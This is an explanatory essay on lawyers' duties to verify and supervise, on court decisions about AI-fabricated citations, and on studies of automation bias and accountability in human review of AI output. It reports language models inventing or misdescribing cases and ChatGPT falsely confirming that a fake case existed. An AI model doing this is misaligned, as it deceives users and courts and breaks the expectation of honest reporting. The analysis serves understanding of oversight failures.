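# How professional duties to supervise shape human review of AI work

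## Lawyers' duties and the record of fabricated filings

A lawyer who files a document with a court is personally responsible for its contents, and a lawyer who directs other people's work is responsible, within limits, for what they do. Both duties long predate computers and developed around junior lawyers, clerks and paralegals, who write much of what senior lawyers sign. Since late 2022, lawyers have also given drafting and research to AI assistants, which use a language model to draft, research or carry out tasks for a person. These assistants write fluent legal prose, but some of the cases they cite do not exist. Judges in dozens of countries have now written more than 2,000 decisions about such filings, which gives the legal profession an unusually public record of people failing to review a machine's work. About two thirds of the known cases come from the United States, so the American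 rules matter most.

### Why language models invent citations

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. American case citations follow a fixed format: two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. The model learns this format far better than it learns individual cases, because the format appears constantly in the training text while an obscure case may appear only once or twice. When a lawyer asks for authority on a narrow point, the model is therefore likely to produce a citation whether or not a suitable case exists. Unless it is connected to a case database, it does not look anything up.

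Training could in principle teach a model to admit that it has no answer. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, summarises Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why this often fails, which is that the usual scoring rewards guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and any guess that might be right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If each wrong answer instead loses k points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1+k), or 90% when k is 9. Court filings are much closer to the test with penalties, because a false citation can harm a lawyer far more than an extra hour of research would.

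Demir measured the habit with CaseHOLD, an existing test built from real court opinions. Each passage cites a case but leaves out its holding (the point of law the case decided), and the model has to choose the missing holding from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of 5,314 items. Six text-generating models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. They were inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, and stronger ones may do better.

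To measure how often false citations appear in ordinary drafting, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. About 25% were false with the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025, when the test ended. One typical false citation, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas", gave a volume and page number where the law reports print a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so a reader had more to check and was less likely to spot a fake from memory.

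All of these are fabricated citations, which are references to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. A misrepresented authority is a real source cited for something it does not say. Connecting a model to a case database helps mostly with fabrication, because the model can still misdescribe a real case it finds. Research tools sold to lawyers also make errors.

### What a signature certifies

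Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 governs the papers in civil cases before US federal trial courts. At least one lawyer must sign every pleading, written motion and other paper, and a party without a lawyer signs personally. Under the rule, as reprinted in Crushendo's *Rule 11*, a page for law students, anyone who presents a paper certifies it to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under ...". They certify, among other things, that the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The duty also applies to a lawyer who later argues from a paper in court.

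An honest belief does not satisfy Rule 11 if a reasonable inquiry would have shown it to be wrong. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Comm. Enterprises* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this objective standard to a company that had signed court papers itself. Business Guides published trade directories and planted false entries in them to catch copyists. It accused a competitor of copying ten of these entries. The trial judge's law clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses concerned and found that nine of the ten entries contained nothing false. Rule 11 does not list the steps an inquiry must include, but the case suggests that it can require checks like these calls.

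Lawyers must follow professional conduct rules as well as the court's own rules. The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national association of lawyers, writes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers in a state once that state's authorities adopt them, often with changes. Model Rule 1.1 requires competence, meaning the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs. Model Rule 3.3, on candour to the court, forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a judge and requires the lawyer to correct an earlier false statement if it was material.

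The word "knowingly" leaves a gap in Rule 3.3. A lawyer who files an invented case without looking it up does not know it is invented, so they may not breach that part of the rule on the day of filing, though they have probably breached Rule 1.1 and Rule 11. Once somebody points out the error, the lawyer has a duty to correct it. In practice, lawyers tend to treat these rules as a single duty. A speaker in the ABA Journal's *ABA Techshow* described a duty of candour and competence to verify every piece of information that goes to the court, and advised anyone who had filed a fake case to write to the judge at once. Demir notes that the State Bar of California has proposed to close the gap by adding a verification requirement to its candour rule.

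### Supervising someone else's work

Model Rule 5.1 sets separate duties for lawyers who manage a firm and those who directly supervise other lawyers. The Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers and Supervisory Lawyers* follows the model text. It requires partners and others with comparable authority to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures in effect "giving reasonable assurance" that its lawyers obey the conduct rules. One such measure would be a rule that someone must read every cited case before filing. A lawyer with direct authority over a colleague must make reasonable efforts to ensure that that colleague obeys the rules. That might mean asking an associate which of the cases in a draft she has opened.

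Despite these two duties, a supervisor can be held responsible for a junior's breach under the last part of the American Bar Association's *Rule 5.1* only if they ordered the conduct, knowingly approved it, or learned of it while there was still time to limit the damage and did nothing reasonable about it.

The American Bar Association's *Rule 5.3* applies the same structure to nonlawyers such as paralegals and clerks, whose conduct must be compatible with the lawyer's obligations. The Minnesota State Bar Association's *Your ethical duty of supervision* (2019) warns managers that sending people to ethics courses does not by itself meet the duty to have effective measures in place, or relieve direct supervisors of their duty.

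A lawyer's duty to check their own filing covers a particular document, while the duty to supervise covers how a person or firm works. The rules on supervision require reasonable efforts, so a supervisor can meet the duty even if an error gets through, or breach it in a year when every citation is correct.

Both duties applied in the Utah case of *Garner v. Kadince* (2025), which is listed in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions. An unlicensed law clerk queried ChatGPT, and fabricated citations from the answer ended up in a petition. Neither of the responsible lawyers reviewed the contents before filing. They told the court that they had not known about the AI, and the firm had no policy on its use. Checking the petition against its sources would have exposed the fake cases even without a policy, and a policy would have done little if the lawyers had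 kept filing documents without reading them.

### Sanction and discipline

A sanction is a penalty imposed by the court that received the filing, such as a fine, an order to pay the other side's fees, or a struck motion. Discipline is action by a bar authority or a court against a lawyer's licence or right to practise. The same brief can lead to both, but a sanction is roughly a response to the filing, while discipline concerns whether the lawyer should go on practising.

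In *Delano Crossing v. County of Wright* (2025), a lawyer for a Minnesota county filed a brief with five invented cases. According to Charlotin's summary, the Minnesota Tax Court found that she had breached the state's version of Rule 11. It declined to fine her but referred her conduct to the state's Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board for the board to consider discipline. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, describes a case in which a lawyer was disciplined, Colorado's *People v. Crabill* (2023). The lawyer had found the fake citations before a hearing, said nothing, and then blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.

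Neither monetary sanctions nor disciplinary referrals are routine. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Langham (2026) counted 524 American entries in Charlotin's database for 2025 and found 97 monetary sanctions and 59 disciplinary referrals among them. More than half of the entries involve people who represent themselves and do not have a law licence that could be revoked.

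### *Mata v. Avianca* and two kinds of review

The case that made the problem famous was an injury claim against an airline in the federal court in Manhattan. One lawyer, Steven Schwartz, did the research with ChatGPT. Another, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to that court. LoDuca did not look up any of the cases the brief cited. The airline's lawyers could not find several of them, and when the judge asked for copies, the two men supplied text that ChatGPT had also produced.

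In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. He based his reasoning on the signer's certification under Rule 11, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He also found bad faith, citing conscious avoidance and misleading statements to the court, so the penalty was for the cover-up as well as the brief.

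Schwartz did make a check of sorts. He asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. But verification means comparing a piece of work with the sources it relies on, in a way that could reveal an error, and his question did not do that. Liu and colleagues describe a brief in the Pennsylvania case *Jakes v. Youngblood* with an error that verification would have caught. The brief cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real decision, for a rule about what a person claiming defamation must show. A reviewer who looked for the rule at the cited pages of *Blackwell* would not have found it, and would have had to remove the sentence.

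Rubber-stamp review is approval given without a check that could have led to refusal. In *Versant Funding v. Teras Breakbulk Ocean Navigation Enterprises* (2025), a Florida federal case in Charlotin's database, one lawyer used an AI tool to draft a response that cited an invented case. A second lawyer, acting as local counsel, signed and filed it without checking the content. Both had put their names to the response without looking for the case. The court fined the drafter $1,000 and the local counsel $500.

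### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started his database in April 2025 after noticing while teaching how little data existed on the problem. Its entries go back to 2023, and *Mata* was the second American one. Charlotin includes a decision when the judge discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on invented material. He also uses his judgement to include some decisions in which nobody confirmed the suspected AI use.

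The collection has grown fast. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712 decisions in late December 2025. Demir's count from October 2026 was 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gave a total of 2,334 by 23 November. In 933 of the decisions in Demir's count, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support. Many of these entries also involve fabrications, so subtracting the 933 from the total does not give the number of fabrication cases.

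Most entries worldwide involve people representing themselves, and Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. About two in five American entries involve lawyers, a share that has barely changed as the totals have grown. In a separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) found a much smaller share of lawyers, but the classification was provisional and left 18 of the 100 entries mixed or unclear.

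| Collection and period | Entries | Self-represented | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2025 (Langham) | 524 | 308 | 208 |
| US, 2026 to 27 July (Langham) | 668 | 405 | 256 |
| US, all years to 12 October 2026 (Vaquill) | 1,492 | 885 | 587 |
| UK, to October 2026 (Lee) | 100 | 64 | 18 |

The few remaining American entries involve judges, expert witnesses, prosecutors and others. Lee warns against reading the shares as error rates for each group, and this also applies to the American figures, because nobody knows how many filings each group drafted with AI.

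In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, cited Charlotin's figures and said the problem of fabricated filings showed "no sign of abating". Robert reports that cases have since fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline to better models and tools, and thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

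Some of that fall may reflect a delay in finding decisions. Subtracting the 2026 quarters from the November total leaves 944 decisions from 2025 and earlier, compared with the 712 that Bloomberg Government reported at the end of 2025. Charlotin's count for that period has therefore grown by about a third. The drop from the first quarter of 2026 to the third is under a fifth, and late additions could shrink or erase it. The fourth quarter is harder to explain by delay, because at its pace so far it would end near 200 decisions.

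Even a settled fall would have several possible causes. An entry appears only after a chain of events, and the expected number of entries can be written as

N = F × e × m × d × w

where F is the number of filings drafted with AI, e is the share of drafts that contain a serious error, m is the share of those errors that review before filing misses, d is the share that an opponent or judge then notices, and w is the share of noticed errors that a judge writes about. Charlotin can observe only N. Better models lower e, and more careful lawyers lower m, and the count falls in the same way for either reason. It also falls if judges tire of the subject and stop writing about it.

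The chain also distorts the make-up of the record. An opponent can find out with one search that a case does not exist, but has to read a real case to find out that it does not support the brief. Misrepresented authorities are therefore probably more common, relative to fabricated ones, than the 42% suggests. Coverage is also uneven. Charlotin says he finds American decisions more easily because American court information is more accessible.

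The most useful missing figure is the number of AI-assisted filings. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a Stanford estimate that more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use. Those signs aren't proof, and the two counties may not represent the country. But if the estimate is anywhere near right, AI-assisted filings vastly outnumber those that lead to a judge's written complaint. We don't know how many of the rest were read carefully, because the database leaves out both lawyers who opened every case and removed a fake one and lawyers who checked nothing but happened to have a clean draft.

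## Why reviewers approve work they have not checked

The lawyers who signed the filings in *Mata* and, two years later, *Versant* had not looked up the cases cited in them. Such a filing looks the same whether the signer was lazy, ignorant, dishonest or too trusting of a machine. Anyone writing a rule of review has to distinguish these causes, because a training course that may help an ignorant lawyer will do nothing about a dishonest one.

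### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. A lawyer who cites a case that an AI assistant invented has made a commission error.

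Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They had to keep a marker on a moving target, watch a set of gauges, and press a button when a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events. The experimenters told these students that the aid sometimes erred but the gauges and map never did. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still did better overall, handling about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for the rest.

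The students who made more errors with the aid tended to believe that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges. Answers to a questionnaire suggest that the errors were not just due to laziness or ignorance. The students with the aid reported trying as hard as the others, and they knew it could be wrong. They even underrated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Dishonesty doesn't explain the errors either, because it means claiming a check that never happened or standing by work one knows to be false, and the students had nothing to lie about.

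One person can have several of these failings in turn. Steven Schwartz, who asked ChatGPT whether a case it had given him was real, seems to have started with ignorance and misplaced trust, and later made misleading statements to the court.

Expertise weakens automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

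### Orders to verify, second reviewers and accountability

Skitka tested the obvious remedy, ordering people to verify, in a second experiment with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. One group heard that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, while the other two heard that they must. One of those two also received an explanation of the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

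Neither the order to verify on its own, nor the on-screen prompt, nor the second person significantly affected either kind of error. Explaining the errors cut the number of wrong instructions that students obeyed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Students given only the order obeyed 3.31 wrong instructions. Each training group had only about 32 crews, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Even so, a firm whose AI policy tells lawyers to verify and adds a second signature is relying on two measures that had no significant effect here.

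The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, meaning whether people expect to answer for what they did. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in 2000 in a similar simulated flight. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. Wilkins (2019) reviews this work in a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, and cautions that the researcher stayed present as an authority figure and that most such experiments were short. The researcher's presence matters here because a partner does not usually sit with an associate who is checking citations.

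The effect of accountability also depends on when people learn that they will have to justify a decision, and to whom. According to Wilkins's summary of Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 research review, accountability usually helped most when people learned before deciding that they would have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they did not know. Because they cannot guess which answer the audience wants, they have a reason to examine the evidence more closely. People who know what the audience wants tend to shift their views towards it. Those who are asked for reasons only after committing to a decision tend to put their effort into defending it.

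A judge's order to explain a fake citation comes after the brief has been filed. An associate has more reason to think critically if she knows in advance that a partner will pick three of her cited cases and ask her to show where each one supports the brief.

Accountability had a less clear effect on professional pilots than on students. Mosier and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

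### Bonuses, penalties and responsibility for AI output

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tested how money and formal responsibility affect people who use AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five of them, with 3,132 participants in total. Participants were asked about small visual details in films and offered AI advice that was nearly always wrong. They could always decline to answer, much as a reviewer can refuse to approve.

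One experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence. With no money at stake, people without AI declined 17% of the questions and got 28% right. People with AI declined 1% and got 10% right, yet their average confidence was 75.9, compared with 29.6 for those without AI. Other participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Under these stakes, people with access to AI asked for its advice less often and got 17% right, compared with 33% for people without AI. In the next experiment, a reminder of the stakes came before every question. People with AI then declined 8% of questions, up from 2% without stakes, but people without AI declined 41%.

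Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), found a similar pattern among 1,372 people solving reasoning puzzles. In their first experiment, faulty AI answers lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with no AI. In a later experiment, paying people for each item and giving them feedback did not remove the effect.

A more remote reward, a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants, had no clear effect on accuracy in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The study asked 2,784 people to compare suggestions about companies' greenhouse gas emissions with tables from company reports, which is close to checking a citation against its source. The researchers wrote the suggestions, planted errors in them and presented them as an AI's.

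The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as two confused digits, and 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. A bonus cannot supply knowledge that reviewers lack, and they often need such knowledge to find a misrepresented authority. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts. When participants had to enter the right figure each time they rejected one as wrong, they rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so accuracy hardly changed.

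Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and this made no difference to how people treated the later ones. But three suggestions are a poor substitute for months of good experience with a tool. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that a run of correct legal analysis makes a lawyer relax just before a fabrication appears. That is plausible, but they derived the run from a much simplified model of how a language model works and did not observe any lawyers.

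An accuracy bonus also made no significant difference in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where raters working without AI help scored 67.3% with no bonus and 68.9% with one. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports more success from a bonus tied to cases where human judgement was likely to improve on the AI's, but this bonus added mental effort and fewer people completed the task. These results suggest that an incentive works better when it is tied to the particular item under review than when it rewards good performance overall.

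Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested how assigning responsibility affects licensed physicians' diagnoses. They had 96 physicians in four groups diagnose ten written cases. After each diagnosis, the physician saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise if it differed. Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% of the final diagnoses right, compared with 59.2% in the control group. With 24 people in each group, the true effect of full responsibility could be anywhere from about nine points worse to ten points better. Physicians who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6% right, a drop that could be due to chance.

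The best result, 71.7%, came from physicians who saw a reminder about responsibility when they and the AI disagreed. This approach would be hard to copy in a law office. The physicians had already written down their own diagnoses, but a lawyer who reads a finished AI draft usually has no independent answer to compare it with, so no disagreement would trigger the reminder. Also, when a physician and the AI agreed on a wrong diagnosis, the program moved on to the next case.

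Fear of liability can also encourage reviewers to accept AI advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a randomised trial that used the story of a cancer patient harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected the chemotherapy dose an AI recommended. If people blame a doctor less for following the AI's advice, a doctor who worries about lawsuits has a reason not to challenge it.

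### How sanctioned lawyers explained themselves

For *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (2025), the news site 404 Media searched court records for lawyers' own accounts of what went wrong. It found that they most often blamed their assistants. The lawyers were writing to judges who might punish them, so their accounts probably include some of the defensive justification that Lerner and Tetlock describe. But the accounts are specific enough to sort by what might have led the lawyers to really check the work.

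| Explanation | Example in 404 Media's collection | Possible cure |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | An Indiana lawyer had three days for a brief and filed a paralegal's draft without careful review | Time reserved for checking, an extension, or fewer citations |
| Trust in a colleague | A Hawaii lawyer relied on a freelance attorney from an earlier job | Copies of the cited pages along with the draft |
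| Trust in a product | A Louisiana lawyer said she had verified citations with an AI-assisted version of Westlaw | Reading the decision itself |
| Not knowing that anyone had used AI | A Texas lawyer's law clerk used it for a draft without his knowledge | The same check for every draft, whoever or whatever wrote it |
| Not knowing that AI invents sources | A California lawyer, whom an appeals court fined $10,000 | Training |
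| Illness or grief | A New York lawyer's husband had recently died | A colleague who takes over the review |

Each year fewer lawyers are unaware that AI can fabricate, so training has less effect. Restrepo and colleagues point out that lawyers in the first wave of cases often said they had not known about the risk, and that ethics guidance since 2024, including the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, has made this excuse much weaker. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, observes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and courses. University of Washington law library director Carla Wale told Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that she was surprised lawyers were still doing this after so much news coverage. A lawyer who has taken a course and still files a fake case probably lacks the time to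 check, or a strong enough reason to.

Not knowing that a tool or a clerk used AI also explains less than it seems to about why reviewers miss invented cases, because a reviewer who opens each cited case will find the invented ones whatever their source. The Texas lawyer responded to his clerk's fake citations by banning AI from the office and requiring a printout of every cited case with the relevant passage marked. The printouts would have exposed the fake cases, but the ban works only if the staff obey it.

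Several of these lawyers trusted a person who had trusted a machine, and the Hawaii lawyer was not even sure that the freelance attorney had used AI. Automation bias is the wrong name for this, though it resembles what happened to Skitka's pairs, where having a second person watch the gauges made no difference. A remedy that addresses only people's attitude to AI would not help in these cases.

Courts sometimes excuse lawyers for trusting a reputable source. In *Gharavi v. Google* (2026), which Charlotin lists, a lawyer's declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin criminal case that Bloomberg Law had reported. The judge found the error inadvertent, neither reckless nor in bad faith, and denied sanctions.

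None of the lawyers quoted by 404 Media confessed to lying, but lawyers would be unlikely to do so, so Colorado's *People v. Crabill* is a better guide to dishonesty. The lawyer in that case found the fake citations before the hearing and kept quiet. More time or training would not have helped, because he already knew the citations were fake.

### Judging the process or the outcome

Process accountability means having to justify how you reached a decision, while outcome accountability means being judged only by how the decision turned out. Rule 11 mixes the two, because it requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry, but a judge seldom checks whether they did until a bad citation has turned up.

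Psychologists have often favoured process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review the research on its benefits and point out blind spots in it. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no significant difference overall. People did better under process accountability in three simple tasks, by 0.96 standard deviations, and better under outcome accountability in six complex ones, by 0.48.

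The split is only suggestive, because results varied widely within both groups of tasks and one of the three "simple" tasks was thinking up ideas for a product. The paper also lists identical group sizes for two experiments, which looks like a copying mistake. No participant in the nine experiments had to check a document against its sources.

Earlier experiments support the same split. In *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, De Langhe and colleagues (2011) had people make judgements from several pieces of information. Process accountability improved their judgement when each piece counted separately, but not when the meaning of one piece depended on the others.

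Checking whether a case exists is simple and follows a fixed procedure, so this evidence favours judging the process. Deciding whether a case supports an argument is harder, and a lawyer who can prove she opened the right page may still have misread it.

Judging work only by its outcome is also risky when errors are uncommon, because unchecked work will often contain none. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson measured a false citation rate of 1.23% for GPT-4o. If errors occur independently, a lawyer who files a brief with ten GPT-4o citations and checks none of them has a 0.9877¹⁰, or about 88%, chance of filing no false ones. A supervisor who looks only at results will take such a brief for careful work. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, the chance is still about 50%.

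Judging the process avoids this problem only if the process includes checking the work. A lawyer can tick a box marked "citations verified" without opening a single case, and the ticked box is easy to defend afterwards. A supervisor who asks only for the tick gets better records, but the review is still a rubber stamp.

### Whether the results apply to lawyers

Most of these participants were students or paid online volunteers, who had little to lose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their own work. Three of the nine also gave experts realistic tasks, and found much weaker evidence of bias. The survey's explanation is that many laboratory participants had no reason to review the AI's advice properly.

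Lawyers do have a reason to check AI work, since they can be sanctioned for errors, but those in Charlotin's database still failed to check. Fear of a sanction may have kept other lawyers out of the database. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants lost 10 cents for every wrong answer, whereas a lawyer who files an unread brief usually loses nothing, so a lawyer's incentive to check depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the size of the penalty.

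Other features of the experiments made checking easier than it is in practice. Skitka's students had the gauges in front of them and worked for about an hour, whereas a lawyer has to open another database and read, perhaps for the hundredth time that month. Beck and colleagues showed the source table on the same screen as the AI's suggestion, and participants still accepted nearly a fifth of the figures that contained simple errors.

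## Deciding which people must answer for the work

Several people may handle a brief before a judge sees it. An associate or a law clerk drafts it, a lawyer signs it, and a partner supervises them both. If the case is in another state, a local lawyer usually adds their name so that the firm can appear there. When a citation turns out to be fake, each of these people can say that someone else should have caught it.

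The drafter can check the work with the least effort, because she knows which passages came from an AI assistant and has to open the cases anyway to describe them properly. But she has already accepted the AI's answer once, so she is less likely than the others to question it. She may also be a clerk without a law licence, who does not certify anything to the court.

The signer is the easiest person for a court to identify, because Rule 11 ties the certification to the lawyer who presents the paper. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a signer cannot leave the checking to "some trusted subordinate". In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.COM Inc* (2026), Judge Kearney of a federal court in Pennsylvania relied on this passage and called the responsibility nondelegable.

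Calling a duty "nondelegable" can mean that a lawyer may hand the work to someone else but still has to answer for the result. A signer whose paralegal checks every citation well has then done nothing wrong. It can also mean that the lawyer must do the work personally, in which case the same signer has breached the duty even if every citation is correct.

In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a California appeals court expected a lawyer to check AI-generated quotations himself, not just delegate the task to a paralegal. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) reprints part of the decision. The lawyer, Floyd, used AI to add quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial. He said he had asked his paralegal to verify them, but she said she thought he had already done so. Some were fictitious. The court wrote that the plan "would have been inappropriate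 even if it had not gone awry" because Floyd had never meant to read the cases himself. It ordered him to pay $1,500.

A supervisor who does not sign the brief still decides how much time the drafter gets and which tools the firm buys. But he may oversee dozens of briefs, and one bad citation doesn't prove that he supervised badly. Local counsel has the judge's trust as a member of the court's own bar, though he may not receive the finished draft until just before the deadline.

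### *Hill v. Workday*

In *Hill v. Workday, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California fined a supervisor who had not drafted, read or signed the document in question. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) says the case appears to be rare because the judge punished the lawyer mainly for failing to oversee a colleague.

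Anthony Hill sued his former employer, the software company Workday, for discrimination. In July 2025 the two sides sent Judge Peter Kang a joint letter about discovery, the stage in which the parties demand information from each other. Katherine Cervantes, a lawyer at the Webb Law Group, drafted Hill's part with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw that her firm was trying for the first time. She asked a paralegal to review the citations and signed the letter. The letter cited one case that did not exist and misrepresented the holding of another. The signature block also named Lenden Webb, who owns the firm and supervised Cervantes.

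Kang dealt with Cervantes first, in *Hill v. Workday, Inc* (2025). He noted that her explanations had shifted. She first suggested a software glitch and later a copy-and-paste error, although the docket number, court and date in the citation did not match one another. But she had replied the same day and accepted responsibility, and Kang thought her inexperience might have contributed. He admonished her publicly and ordered four hours of training, but did not fine her. He wrote that responsibility for the accuracy of the firm's filings "rests squarely" with Webb.

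Webb had not come to the hearing. He later explained that he had a deposition that day and had not thought the judge's order concerned him, because he had done none of the research or drafting. He also missed the next order because, he said, he did not receive the court's electronic notice after Hill had stopped using the firm. Kang accepted these explanations, so the fine is for Webb's supervision, not his absence.

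At a second hearing, in November 2025, Webb admitted that he had not read the letter, checked it or supervised Cervantes's use of the tool. He had trained her himself and worked with her for seven years. He had read the vendor's disclaimer about accuracy, but said a sales representative had told him there was "no way" the program could invent a case.

Kang could not use Rule 11, because Rule 11(d) exempts discovery motions. The committee behind the exemption expected the discovery rules to deal with misconduct in those motions, but they give a judge no basis for punishing false statements of law. Kang took this reading from *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama decision about fake citations. He relied instead on his court's inherent power to discipline lawyers and on its local rules, which oblige lawyers to follow California's conduct rules. (In the 2025 order he had explained the same exemption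 and then admonished Cervantes for breaching Rule 11 anyway.)

California's version of Rule 5.1 did not make Webb answerable for Cervantes's own breach, since nobody suggested that he had known of it in time. But he was still answerable for his own supervision of her. The rule required him to make reasonable efforts to supervise her, and according to the State Bar's comment on the rule, a supervisor can fail to do this without knowing about the junior's conduct.

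Judge Kang went further than the text of the rule when he wrote that a supervising lawyer should "at minimum" read all pleadings and check their citations. The rule requires reasonable efforts, which might well mean reading everything for the head of a small office but could hardly mean that for a partner with 40 associates. He also applied a Supreme Court statement about what "the signer" certifies to any lawyer "whose name appears on a court filing". Webb's name was on the letter, but he had not signed it.

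In April 2026 Kang ordered Webb to pay $1,001 without help from the firm. He also ordered four hours of training, half of it on supervising juniors and staff, and told Webb to circulate the orders to every lawyer and paralegal in the office. By then Webb had flown ten staff to a legal technology conference in Boston, set up weekly training sessions, introduced citation-checking software, and told his staff to compare every cited authority with its source.

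Kang welcomed these steps but noted "with some lingering concern" that Webb had described no new procedure for checking citations himself. The concern is fair, because Webb's remedies gave all the work to the people who had failed to do it in July 2025. He could carry them out fully and still let his name appear on briefs he had not opened. But the training, circulation and fine that Kang imposed did not require him to read future briefs either.

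### The partner who signs

A supervisor who also signs the work is easier to hold responsible for it. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District* (spelled *Billips* in some accounts), a Mississippi case, an associate named Jane Watson wrote a memorandum with the help of the chatbot Grok. The memorandum cited one nonexistent case and misrepresented three holdings, according to LexBlog. Her supervising partner, Nick Norris, also signed it without reading any of the cases, which he had assumed were correct.

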